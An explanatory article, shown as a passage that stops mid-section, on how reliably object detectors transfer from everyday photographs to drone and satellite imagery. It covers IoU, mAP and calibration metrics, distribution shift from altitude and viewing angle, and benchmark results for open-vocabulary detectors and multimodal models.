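# How reliable object detectors are when moved from everyday photos to overhead imagery

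## How a detector's boxes, labels and scores are judged

An object detector is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that draws boxes around the objects in an image. Each box has a class label ("car", "ship") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Most detectors are trained on photographs taken at ground level. Relief agencies, tax offices, insurers and armed forces run them on overhead imagery (images of the ground taken from drones, aircraft or satellites). Users need to know how often the boxes are right and whether the scores reflect that, and both can change when the type of image changes.

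Both went wrong at once in a US Air Force test. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then an assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described the test in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a news story that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) listed on 13 December 2021. An experimental target recogniser started with slanted views from one sensor, used to search for a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from a second sensor, used to search for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", with about 90% confidence.

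These numbers are weak evidence because they come from one official's spoken account, with no published data on how many images were used, what counted as a correct answer or how the 90% was obtained. A 25% success rate could mean that a quarter of the program's boxes were on missiles or that the program found a quarter of the missiles, which are different failures. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator cited by Defense One, makes the same criticism more generally, saying that programs are brittle when they are trained on too many images from one vantage point and too few from other angles, distances and conditions. Carmakers can collect more pictures of pedestrians, but pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are harder to get.

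### From pixels to boxes

Suppose we run Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector from 2015, on a drone photo of a car park. Its encoder converts the pixels into features, which are grids of numbers that respond to edges, textures and shapes. A second part scans these features and proposes regions that may contain an object. A third part adjusts each region's box and computes a probability for each class it was trained to detect and for "background", which means nothing of interest. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2022) examines a version that makes 1,000 predictions per image, though the car park may hold only forty cars.

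So the software has to discard most of the predictions. It first removes every prediction whose highest class probability falls below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually sit on the same car, so it keeps the one with the highest score, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and moves on to the next car. Engineers call this non-maximum suppression. Finally, it keeps only the highest-scoring boxes, up to a set limit.

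Other designs skip some of these steps. One-stage detectors such as RetinaNet predict boxes and classes in a single pass, without separate proposals. They are faster, but Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023) warn in *Beyond Classification* that they may be less accurate and may struggle with small objects. DETR, a transformer-based detector, outputs a fixed set of 100 predictions and learns during training to avoid duplicates, so it doesn't need a later step to remove them.

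Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, found that training teaches DETR to give one box per object a meaningful score and pushes the scores of the spare boxes towards zero, even when those boxes also fit the object accurately. A low score can therefore mean either that the object is doubtful or that the box is a spare, and the user can't tell which from the output.

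Someone also has to choose the threshold, and people choose different values. Park and colleagues cite 0.7 as an example from DETR's official demonstration and 0.3 from earlier studies of score reliability. The same network might return 25 boxes for the same image of the car park at 0.7 and 50 at 0.3.

### Right boxes, wrong boxes, missed objects

A label either matches or it doesn't. A box almost never matches the true outline exactly, so evaluators need a rule for close enough, and the usual rule is intersection over union (IoU):

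$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the two boxes overlap}}{\text{area the two boxes cover together}}$$

Take a true box 10 pixels square and a predicted box of the same size that has slipped sideways. If it is off by 3 pixels, the boxes share 70 pixels out of 130 and the IoU is 0.54. If it is off by 4, they share 60 out of 140 and the IoU is 0.43. Under the common cutoff of 0.5, the first box is a hit and the second a false alarm. (The fewer pixels an object covers, the more a given slip costs, as Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, show for people in drone thermal images.)

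With hits and false alarms settled, three ratios follow. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right. Recall is the share of the real objects that the detector found. F1 combines them, and it is low if either is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the earlier example of a car park with forty cars, a detector might return 25 boxes at a threshold of 0.7, of which 24 are right. Precision is then 0.96, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.74. At a threshold of 0.3, it might return 50 boxes, of which 36 are right, giving a precision of 0.72, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.80. F1 is higher at the lower threshold, but a tax office that sends a bill for every box might still choose the higher one, because it would send 1 wrong bill instead of 14.

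Published comparisons usually report mean average precision (mAP), which covers all score thresholds, rather than results at a single one. To calculate it, evaluators rank every box of one class from highest score to lowest and record precision and recall as they add each box. The area under the resulting curve is the average precision for that class, and the mean over classes is mAP. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) traces average precision in this field to the PASCAL VOC image-recognition challenge of 2007. mAP also depends on the IoU cutoff, which is usually included in its name. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) gives the two common versions: mAP@50 uses a cutoff of 0.5, and mAP@50:95 averages over cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, which rewards tighter boxes.

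mAP is a reasonable way to rank detectors in a competition. It is a poor guide for somebody who has to run one. As *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) points out, a deployed detector needs one fixed threshold, and mAP comes from a whole range of them. Nor does it help in choosing one. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, plotted average precision against the threshold for five detectors on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and every curve peaked at a threshold of zero. Extra low-scoring boxes at the bottom of the list cost almost nothing and occasionally find something, so the measure favours keeping them all. No user wants them all.

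Fixing a threshold can also change how detectors rank. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), YOLO11n had the highest mAP on orchard images. At a threshold of 0.05, however, it produced more false positives than the related detector YOLOv10n, and its F1 of 0.752 was not the highest.

A careful evaluator tunes the threshold for each model. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting dangerous rip currents, does this by trying many thresholds on validation images, choosing the one that maximises F2 (similar to F1, but with more weight on recall), and fixing it before the final test. This is sound as long as later images resemble the validation images. They may not if a user moves the detector to a new sensor and keeps the threshold tuned on the old one.

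mAP has a further blind spot, and it matters more for what follows. The scores enter the calculation only through their order. Halve every score a detector outputs and its mAP stays exactly where it was. A detector can lead the table with scores that mean nothing as probabilities.

### What a score should mean

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it scores at 0.8 are correct. Remote sensing specialists also use "calibration" for the adjustment of sensors, which causes some confusion. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 papers on geospatial foundation models, which are general-purpose encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images. Every mention of calibration in those papers referred to the sensor, and none of the papers reported a measure of whether the model's scores matched its accuracy.

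The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort the predictions into groups, or bins, with similar scores. In each bin they compare the mean score with the share of correct predictions, and then they average the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean score}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of predictions and *n_b* is the number in bin *b*. Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes. Fifty have an average score of 0.9, and 30 of those are correct, so the accuracy in that bin is 0.6 and the difference between score and accuracy is 0.3. The other fifty have an average score of 0.5, and 25 are correct, so the difference is zero. Each bin holds half the boxes, so the ECE is half of 0.3 plus half of 0, or 0.15.

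ECE ignores direction, because the formula takes absolute values. *V-ECE* (2026) makes the point in a sentence: a calibration error doesn't show which way the model is wrong. For that one needs the signed gap, the mean score minus accuracy. In the example the mean score is 0.70 and 55 boxes of 100 are correct, so the signed gap is +0.15, and the plus sign means overconfidence. (Some papers subtract the other way round. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) a positive number means underconfidence.)

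The two measures agree here because the bins don't err in opposite directions. If 40 of the second bin's 50 boxes were correct instead, that bin would be underconfident by 0.3 while the first remained overconfident by 0.3. The signed gap would fall to zero and the ECE would rise to 0.30. Because a signed gap of zero can hide errors that cancel out across bins, it makes sense to report both figures.

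Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident matters to people who act on its scores. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports a mean confidence of 0.553 and an accuracy of 0.767 for one model, a signed gap of −0.21, although the model's documentation had given the impression that it was overconfident. If staff review every case with a low score, underconfidence wastes their time, while overconfidence lets errors through without review, which is usually worse. If Simpson's 90% was a mean score and his 25% the share of correct answers, the Air Force program had a signed gap of about +0.65 and an ECE at least that large, since ECE can't be smaller than the size of the signed gap.

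Well-calibrated scores can still be unhelpful. Suppose 60% of a detector's boxes are correct and it gives every box a score of 0.6. Its ECE is zero, but the scores don't help anyone decide which boxes to check first. Lehmann and colleagues note this problem for models in general. More accurate models also aren't necessarily better calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that calibration got worse in newer networks even as their error rates fell.

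### Why calibration is harder to pin down for detectors

An image classifier gives one answer per image, and the answer is right or wrong. With a detector, it isn't obvious what to count. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) raises the question of how many non-objects an empty image contains. There is no good answer, so ordinary accuracy, which gives credit for correctly reporting nothing, doesn't work for detectors.

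*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) proposed the substitute that most later work adopted, detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). It uses the formula above with precision in place of accuracy, so of 100 boxes scored at 0.9, 90 should match a real object. D-ECE also lets the bins depend on a box's position and size, because scores can be reliable in the middle of a picture and unreliable at its edges.

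Precision doesn't account for missed objects. A car that the detector overlooked has no box and no score, so it isn't counted in any bin. If a threshold of 0.95 in the car park leaves only three boxes, all of them correct, the D-ECE can't exceed 0.05, even though 37 cars are missing. When Park and colleagues varied the threshold, they got the best D-ECE at values close to 1, where almost no boxes remain.

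Keeping every box distorts the ECE the other way. Most raw predictions have scores near zero and are wrong, so they count as well calibrated. Adding 900 wrong boxes with an average score of 0.02 to the 100 boxes with an ECE of 0.15 lowers the overall ECE to about 0.03, though the 100 boxes that anyone would look at are as badly calibrated as before.

Researchers have mostly dealt with this by measuring D-ECE only on boxes that score above 0.3, a convention that Kuzucu and colleagues criticize. Studies that follow it compute average precision on the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image, so the two metrics are calculated on different sets of boxes. The choice of threshold can also change how detectors rank. One detector in Kuzucu and colleagues' comparison had the worst D-ECE of the five at a threshold of 0.3 and the best at 0.7.

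The IoU cutoff matters at least as much. When Küppers and colleagues evaluated Faster R-CNN on COCO, raising the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.75 increased its D-ECE from 19.2% to 32.5%. The same change increased R-FCN's D-ECE from 11.7% to 26.1%. The networks, images and scores stayed the same, but the stricter cutoff counted some loosely placed boxes as errors, which made their high scores overconfident.

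Even removing duplicate boxes affects the calibration error. On ten classes of street objects from COCO, Huseljic and colleagues measured an error of 0.085 for Faster R-CNN after removing duplicates and 0.030 on its raw output. Their measure uses the probability of every class, while D-ECE uses only that of the reported class. On their simpler set of giraffes and elephants, removing duplicates changed the detector from underconfident to overconfident about the animals.

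Researchers have proposed several repairs. Under localisation-aware ECE, the score should match precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes, so a loose box should get a lower score than a tight one. Kuzucu and colleagues go further and require the score to match the IoU itself, with no cutoff. Park and colleagues propose a measure that averages over real objects instead of boxes and gives a fixed penalty for each object that no box covers. Popordanoska and colleagues show that D-ECE and the first two of these measures belong to one family and differ in what they count as correct. That seems the right way to look at them, because a rescue worker who needs to know whether there is a person in a field can accept an inaccurate box, but an insurer measuring a roof can't. Whichever measure is used, a detector's calibration figure means little without its IoU cutoff and score threshold.

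### Height, angle and the kinds of shift

Overhead imagery adds some measurements that ground photographers rarely think about. Ground sample distance (GSD) is the width on the ground that one pixel covers. For a camera pointing straight down,

$$\text{GSD} = \frac{\text{width of a pixel on the sensor} \times \text{altitude}}{\text{focal length}}$$

A drone camera with 4-micrometre pixels and an 8-millimetre lens has a ground sampling distance (GSD) of 5 centimetres at a height of 100 metres and 10 centimetres at 200 metres. A car 4.5 metres long spans 90 pixels in the first image and 45 in the second. It spans 15 pixels in a satellite image with a GSD of 30 centimetres. The sharpest bands of Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission, have a GSD of 10 metres, so the car spans less than half a pixel and no detector will draw a sensible box around it.

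Nadir is the direction straight down, and an off-nadir view looks down at a slant. In a slanted view, walls become visible, tall things lean away from the camera, and a vehicle shows its side as well as its roof. Each pixel also covers more ground. At 45 degrees off nadir over flat ground, the area a pixel covers is about 1.4 times as wide across the line of sight and twice as long along it as at nadir from the same height. Not all sources measure the angle from nadir. HIT-UAV, the thermal drone benchmark that Zhang and Su use, spans altitudes of 60 to 130 metres and view angles of 30° to 90°, a range that only makes sense if 90° is straight down.

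A change in any of these is a distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. In the simplest kind, called covariate shift, the labels still apply but the pixels look different because of a new sensor, a greater height, snow or haze. Lehmann and colleagues class the same scenes through thicker cloud as a near shift, and a distinctly different sensor or region as a far one. By that standard, going from holiday photographs to satellite images is a very far shift.

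Class frequencies can also change while the objects look the same. Suppose a detector finds 80% of trucks and raises 10 false alarms per 1,000 image tiles. In a district with 100 trucks per 1,000 tiles, it returns 80 correct boxes and 10 wrong ones, a precision of 0.89. In a district with five trucks per 1,000 tiles, it returns 4 correct boxes and 10 wrong ones, a precision of 0.29. The trucks look alike in both districts and the detector's scores are similar, so scores that were about right in the first district are far too high in the second.

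Then there are new classes, objects for which the detector has no label. One might hope for low, hesitant scores that would alert the user. Huseljic and colleagues tested pretrained detectors on photographs containing none of the 80 classes in COCO, and the detectors mostly assigned the unfamiliar objects to the background with high probability. The user of such a detector sees no box and gets no warning. (A rarer case, concept shift, arises when the meaning of a label changes, for instance when two agencies draw the line between "damaged" and "destroyed" differently.)

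A detector does not always do worse on a new dataset; it depends on whether the new images are harder. When the same team moved DETR from COCO to another photo collection, its mAP on street objects fell from 0.49 to 0.38. Its mAP on giraffes and elephants rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.72, probably because the animals in the new pictures were about 50% larger and each picture contained fewer of them.

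In the Air Force test, the new sensor and near-vertical view changed how the target looked, and there were several missiles to find instead of one. We can't tell from Simpson's account how much of the drop came from each change.

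## Detectors trained on everyday photos, applied to overhead images without retraining

Unlike the Air Force program, many of the detectors that people try on overhead imagery were not trained on images taken from the air. A relief team looking for tents or overturned lorries after a flood seldom has thousands of labelled aerial pictures of them, so the obvious shortcut is to download a general-purpose detector and type in what to look for.

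Open-vocabulary detectors can be applied to overhead images without retraining because they take a text prompt instead of a fixed list of classes. A text encoder turns each name in the prompt into a list of numbers, an image encoder does the same for parts of the image, and the detector draws a box where the two lists match closely enough. Zero-shot use means applying a detector to new images or classes without training it further for them.

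### What a ground-level model has learned

In *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, Dabaja and Celik (2026) tested SAM 3, a recent Meta model that outlines every object matching a prompt, by having it choose among 30 scene types for 10,000 aerial images. It was right for 93% of the parking lots, none of the churches or schools, and 38.7% of the images overall. They suggest that one reason for the uneven results is that photos taken from the ground show a car's wheels and a school's rows of windows, while from straight above the car's body hides its wheels and the school is a flat roof. They didn't examine the model's internal features, so this explanation is a hypothesis. CLIP, an older OpenAI model that matches whole images to captions, was also trained on web photos and scores 69% on the same dataset, so such training doesn't rule out success.

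Photographers hold their cameras level, so people and cars appear upright in nearly every everyday photo. In overhead images, a ship can point in any direction. Most detectors draw boxes with sides parallel to the edges of the image. If a ship 40 metres long and 8 metres wide lies at 45 degrees to those edges, 72% of its box is water.

Everyday photos tend to contain a few large objects, while overhead images often contain dozens, most of them tiny. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model returned about six boxes per picture on the COCO photographs. *OVEarth-Bench* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) collected satellite and aerial images in which 92% of the boxes each cover less than 1% of the image.

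*Good at Captioning, Bad at Counting*, an early test of OpenAI's GPT-4V on satellite and aerial images, notes that such images are less common in the training data of models like GPT-4V. Overhead datasets also use labels that few people would write in a caption for an everyday photo. Given only class names, SAM 3 scored an average precision of 60.2 on "airplane" and 0.6 on "ground track field". Unusual wording can't be the whole problem, though, because SAM 3 scored zero on "airport", which is a common word.

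### Five detectors and eighty classes

In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) measured how much these differences reduce performance. He ran five open-vocabulary detectors on LAE-80C, a benchmark of 3,592 images with 86,558 labelled objects in 80 classes. It combines validation images from four older overhead datasets (DIOR, DOTA-v2.0, FAIR1M and xView). He did not train any of the detectors on overhead datasets for the test.

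He also varied the prompt for one of them, Grounding DINO. It received all 80 class names at once, then only the names of the classes present in each image (3.2 on average), then those names one at a time. Two further runs added synonyms or put "Aerial view of" before each name.

| Detector and prompt | Correct boxes | False boxes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 21,408 | 47,058 | 31.3% | 24.7% | 27.6% |
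| LLMDet | 6,308 | 8,009 | 44.1% | 7.3% | 12.5% |
| YOLOE | 1,767 | 3,045 | 36.7% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| YOLO-World | 1,269 | 1,744 | 42.1% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Grounding DINO, all 80 names | 218 | 1,748 | 11.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Grounding DINO, classes present | 2,650 | 1,151 | 69.7% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| Grounding DINO, classes present, one at a time | 3,409 | 2,233 | 60.4% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Grounding DINO, with synonyms | 2,244 | 1,327 | 62.8% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
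| Grounding DINO, with "Aerial view of" | 2,014 | 160 | 92.6% | 2.3% | 4.5% |

These are bad results. Grounding DINO scores 52.5 mAP on COCO without having trained on it, but here, with the full list of names, it found 218 of 86,558 objects. OWLv2 found more objects than the other four detectors combined, but it produced 2.2 false boxes for each correct one. Tsourveloudis thinks that might be acceptable in search and rescue, where people can discard false alarms and missing a survivor is far worse. He doesn't state how many names he gave the detectors other than Grounding DINO, so it isn't clear which Grounding DINO row to compare them with.

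OWLv2's lead may come from its training data. It learned from about 10 billion pairs of web images and text, while YOLO-World learned from much smaller, curated sets of ground photographs. Dabaja and Celik point out that a collection like OWLv2's may include some overhead views, although Tsourveloudis describes all five detectors as pretrained only on ground-level images.

The "Aerial view of" prompt had the highest precision in the table because it produced very few boxes. Compared with prompting one plain name at a time, it removed 2,073 false boxes but also 1,395 correct ones. Tsourveloudis suggests that the phrase is rare in training captions and makes the detector too strict. The prompt may have had much the same effect as a higher score threshold, which any user could set without changing the prompt. Checking this would require results at several thresholds, and Tsourveloudis reports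 only one.

### Is class confusion the main problem?

Tsourveloudis concludes that "semantic confusion" is the primary bottleneck. Cutting the list of class names from 80 to about three raised Grounding DINO's F1 from 0.5% to 7.4%, and he infers that the detector can pick out the objects but fails to choose between overlapping names. LAE-80C does have awkward names, with separate classes for "vehicle", "small car" and "passenger car", and for chimneys with and without smoke.

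Even after the fifteenfold improvement from 0.5% to 7.4%, Grounding DINO still performed very poorly. With all 80 names, it missed 86,340 objects. Supplying the right names one at a time recovered 3,191 of them, or 3.7%. It still missed the other 83,149, even with a hint that no real user could give, since finding out which classes are present is part of the job. Confusion between names explains the improvement to 7.4%, but little of the gap between that and a usable detector.

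The number of false boxes also suggests that the detector missed most objects. If it had found most of them but misnamed them, there would be tens of thousands of wrongly labelled boxes, but with 80 names in the prompt there were 1,748. A long prompt could also have pushed scores below the threshold. Tsourveloudis suggests something similar, saying that the list spreads the model's attention too thinly. A short list should fix that, but it still left 96% of the objects without a correct box.

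Li and colleagues' benchmark uses different images, and each query describes only one kind of target, so the detector doesn't have to choose from a long list of names. Grounding DINO still found only 5.3% of the objects, close to the 3.9% it found on LAE-80C when given one name at a time.

Dabaja and Celik's experiment with SAM 3 helps narrow down the cause of poor detection. They tested it on DIOR, which has 20 classes, prompting it for each class separately. With class names alone, it scored 11.7 mAP@50:95. They then removed all confusion with absent classes by using the true labels to delete every box whose class wasn't in the image, but the score rose only to 13.1. When they instead gave it one example, a box around a single true object in the image, it scored 67.4.

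That last figure overstates the model's ability because the example counts as a correct detection. In a picture with one airport, the prompt already contains the answer, and the airport score rose from 0 to 92.4. Ships and storage tanks are a fairer test because they tend to appear in groups. Average precision rose from 14.5 to 50.3 for ships and from 25.1 to 49.2 for storage tanks. SAM 3 can evidently draw decent boxes around many overhead objects once it has an example, so its main problem is linking an object's name to how the object looks from above.

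Tsourveloudis seems right that names cause much of the trouble, but wrong about why. Shortening the list of names helps a little, while providing an example of the object helps a great deal, at least with SAM 3. None of these studies gave Grounding DINO an example box, so its failure may also come partly from the image encoder.

### How the measurements affect the LAE-80C scores

Tsourveloudis's scores are hard to compare with other people's, partly because he counts a box as correct if it covers at least 70% of the true object, while most evaluators require an IoU of 0.5. For boxes of the right size, the two rules nearly agree. A 10-pixel box passes both if it is shifted by 3 pixels and fails both if it is shifted by 4. But his rule doesn't penalize oversized boxes, which makes the reported scores too generous. In one of his examples, Grounding DINO draws a single large box over two basketball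 courts. Such a box covers each court completely, although its IoU with either is below 0.5.

His non-maximum suppression has the opposite effect, because it treats two boxes of the same class as duplicates once their IoU passes 0.1. If the same 40-metre ships are moored side by side at 45 degrees with their centres 10 metres apart, the boxes around neighbouring ships have an IoU of 0.46, and those around ships two places apart have an IoU of 0.20. With his cutoff, even a perfect detector would lose at least two ships in every three. Dabaja and Celik used a cutoff of 0.5 for the older detectors they tested, which would keep all the ships.

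The published totals aren't enough to determine which effect is larger. The strict rule probably hurt OWLv2 most, because OWLv2 produced by far the most boxes, and the rule may explain some of the missed objects in crowded harbours and car parks. It can't explain Grounding DINO's results, because Grounding DINO returns only one or two boxes per image, so there are few to delete.

Tsourveloudis reports an F1 for LLMDet of 0.53 on DIOR and 0.12 on FAIR1M, and treats the fall as evidence that a detector that works on one overhead dataset can't be trusted on another. The scores are cumulative, starting with DIOR and adding the other three datasets in turn, so the 0.12 also includes the DIOR and DOTA images. Since the cumulative score fell as the FAIR1M images were added, the score on FAIR1M alone must be below 0.12, which strengthens his point. But FAIR1M has both more objects per image and finer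 classes, and we can't tell from these scores which of the two caused the fall.

### Failed transfer or harder images?

A low score on overhead images can mean that the detector's training doesn't carry over, or that the images would be hard for any detector. Retraining can fix only the first problem. In *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that the detector Cascade R-CNN performs 50% worse on VisDrone, a large set of drone images, than on everyday photos. They also report that Faster R-CNN performs 30% worse on TinyPersons, a collection of distant beach scenes in which most people are under 32 pixels in size. They attribute both drops to the shift from ground-level to aerial images.

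Nguyen and colleagues' comparison can't show how well detectors transfer from everyday photos to overhead images, because it compares scores on datasets with different objects, sizes and labels. The figures also come from reports on two aerial detection competitions, where entrants normally train on the competition's own images. If these detectors were trained that way too, the drops in score measure only how hard the aerial images are.

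Detectors trained on overhead images are a better baseline. *Beyond Open Vocabulary* (2026) reports that Grounding DINO, after retraining on a large overhead collection, reaches an average precision of 83.6 on DIOR at an IoU cutoff of 0.5. Without retraining, the better of the two versions that Dabaja and Celik tested scored 4.3 by the same measure. The studies may have used different versions and settings, but the gap is wide enough to leave little doubt that most of the loss on DIOR comes from failed transfer. On LAE-80C, however, the retrained Grounding DINO reaches only 17.7 mAP and the best retrained detector in the comparison reaches 23.1, so much of the error there remains even after retraining.

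Small objects are one reason detectors do worse on overhead images. Angelidis, Psiris and colleagues (2026), who pooled results from 67 earlier works in *The Gap Is in the Geometry*, describe a case in which only the labels changed. The makers of DOTA, an overhead dataset, added labels for objects under 10 pixels to its existing images. The average precision of eight detectors then fell to 70% of its former value on small vehicles and to 97% on the other 14 classes.

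Yu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they ran the same models with the same scoring on everyday photos (COCO), crowded scenes (Dense200) and drone images (VisDrone). In each cell below, the first figure is F1 at an IoU cutoff of 0.5, and the second is the average over cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Model | Everyday photos | Crowded scenes | Drone images |
|---|---|---|---|
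| Grounding DINO | 81.4 / 60.6 | 27.7 / 24.9 | 47.2 / 34.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 80.8 / 62.8 | 40.4 / 31.2 | 65.4 / 41.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.8 / 62.8 | 86.8 / 65.0 | 65.2 / 37.1 |
| GroundAnything-VLM | 81.5 / 63.7 | 91.6 / 75.6 | 63.0 / 40.7 |

Crowding alone would be enough to explain Grounding DINO's loss on drone images, since the model does even worse on crowded scenes. But it can't explain the loss for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which does better on crowded scenes than on ordinary photos and still drops 15 points on drone images at the looser cutoff.

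At stricter cutoffs the drop is much steeper. At an IoU of 0.95, GPT-6 Astra's F1 falls from 26.1 on everyday photos to 2.7 on drone images. Yu and colleagues explain this with a short derivation. If a predicted box has the right size but has slipped sideways by a distance δ from a true box of width *w*, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{w-\delta}{w+\delta}, \qquad\text{so a cutoff } \eta \text{ allows}\qquad \delta \le w\,\frac{1-\eta}{1+\eta}.$$

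At an IoU cutoff of 0.5, a predicted box can be off by a third of the object's width and still count as correct. That is 30 pixels for a car 90 pixels wide and 5 pixels for one 15 pixels wide. At a cutoff of 0.95, the box can be off by only 1/39 of the width, which is 2.3 pixels for the larger car and 0.4 for the smaller. Few detectors can place a box to within half a pixel, whatever images they were trained on. A rescue team that only needs to know roughly where people are can ignore this part of the accuracy loss.

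Some of the multimodal models may also have trained on VisDrone, which has been public since 2018. Yu and colleagues list the zero-shot status of most of them, including GPT-6 Astra, as unknown. The size of the drop also depends heavily on the measure. In this table, Grounding DINO keeps 58% of its F1 when moved from COCO to VisDrone, whereas Angelidis and colleagues cite a preprint in which an open-vocabulary detector keeps only 13% to 19% of its COCO accuracy on VisDrone.

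### Asking a multimodal model to count, name and locate

Multimodal models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions about images in text, so an analyst can ask one how many aircraft are on an apron without setting up a detector. Tanner (2026), in the post *AI Can Count Aircraft from Space*, reports 87% accuracy at counting and 33% at classification. The post summarises a Springer paper he co-wrote, *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Geospatial Object Identification and Enumeration in Overhead Imagery*. Tanner is a vice president at Innodata, which sells training data for AI.

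In one test, nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, counted the aircraft in 300 small satellite images and sorted them into seven categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at both tasks, scoring nearly 88% on counting and about 55% on classification. Most of the others scored 74–80% on counting and 25–33% on classification. The gap between the two tasks was therefore about 33 points for the best model and somewhere near 50 for a typical one.

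The models often confused large and small civil transport planes. These differ in size, which nobody can measure from an image without the ground sample distance, and the models weren't given it. Tanner attributes the errors to a deeper lack of physical understanding, not to the prompts or the data. His results don't establish that, and he mentions early signs that better prompts, including the scale, improve performance.

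High accuracy in counting aircraft doesn't extend to every other kind of object. *SQuID* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 48.2% of the multiple-choice questions in GEOBench-VLM, a satellite image benchmark, but 29.6% of the counting questions and 18.0% of those about counting vehicles. *GeoSolver* (2026) gives counting accuracies between 25% and 52% for Claude Sonnet 4 and between 29% and 64% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, depending on the test. Planes are probably about the easiest objects to count from above because they are big, have a distinctive outline and stand on bare concrete.

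Angelidis and colleagues found the same weakness in AirCopBench, a set of questions about drone footage. They rescaled scores so that 0 is guessing and 1 is human performance. The median score across 24 models was 0.55 for recognising what is in the scene and 0.11 for counting. But questions about overhead images aren't always harder. All nine models that had also been tested on ground-level spatial reasoning did better on AirCopBench. They did worse than on the ground-level tests mainly in two overhead benchmarks that require relating views from different positions. *Drone-PUR* (2026), which tested 22 general-purpose models on drone images, also found persistent trouble with spatial judgment and with combining views.

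Drawing boxes on overhead imagery used to be the weakest skill of models trained on web images. *Foundation Models for Remote Sensing* (2025) attributed this to the gap between the two kinds of imagery. In *GeoSolver*'s tests, commercial models' boxes typically had an average IoU below 15% with the true ones. Box drawing has improved quickly. In Yu and colleagues' tests on VisDrone, three successive generations of Alibaba's small Qwen models scored an F1 of 33.6, 45.7 and 50.5, and GPT-6 Astra reached 65.2. These results aren't directly comparable with *GeoSolver*'s, which used satellite images and a different task, but the Qwen scores show progress on a fixed set of images.

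### Zero-shot performance in late 2026

The best general models now find about two-thirds of the people and vehicles in drone images, and about a third of the boxes they draw are wrong. On VisDrone, GPT-6 Astra has a recall of 64.6% and a precision of 65.8%. These scores count loosely fitting boxes as correct, and the model may have seen the dataset before.

Satellite and aerial images are much harder for detectors when the list of targets is broad. Li and colleagues' benchmark is the best evidence, because they collected new images for it and covered 172 categories, from farmland to military sites. The top zero-shot detector, Rex-Omni, had an F1 of 24.5%. It found 29% of the objects, and nearly four in five of its boxes were wrong. Grounding DINO scored 9.2% and the largest YOLO-World 3.2%. The best model built for overhead imagery scored 17.1%, below Rex-Omni. The 12 models tested don't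 include GPT-6 Astra or any other large commercial model, which might well score higher.

Li and colleagues also asked the models to find objects that weren't in the image, such as ones that would plausibly appear near an object that was. They scored how well the models distinguished present objects from absent ones, with 0 being no better than guessing and 1 being perfect. Of 48 models with a valid score, 47 got 0.35 or less, so someone who searches for "oil tanker" in an image of a harbour without one may well get a box. The exception was a small Qwen model, which scored 0.60. It was good at recognising that an object was absent but almost never boxed one that was present (its F1 was 0.2%). How well a model outlined objects was almost unrelated to how well it rejected absent ones.

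## Changes of sensor, altitude and viewing angle

Retraining on overhead images recovers much of the accuracy that ground-trained detectors lose. But the retrained detector fits the heights, angles and cameras in its training set, any of which may change on the next flight. Flight height alone varies widely across public drone datasets. Nguyen and colleagues list heights of 2 to 8 metres for UAV-Human, 30 to 100 metres for VisDrone, and 60 to 120 metres for BIRDSAI, a thermal dataset.

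As in the move from everyday photos, a detector can score lower because the new images are harder or only because they are unfamiliar. Training another detector on the new kind of image shows how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity.

### Altitude and ground sample distance

Objects shrink in the image as a drone climbs, which leaves less room for error in placing their boxes. A slip in two directions costs more than the sideways slips in the previous section. If a predicted box has the right width *w* and height *h* but sits δ pixels too far to one side and δ pixels too low, then

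$$\text{IoU} = \frac{(w-\delta)(h-\delta)}{2wh-(w-\delta)(h-\delta)}$$

A car covers about 15 by 6 pixels at a GSD of 0.3 metres. If a box of that size is shifted by 2 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the IoU is 0.41, which fails the usual cutoff of 0.5. The same shift of a box of 150 by 60 pixels gives 0.91. On the ground, the car's box is off by only 60 centimetres in each direction, which would hardly matter to someone looking for the car.

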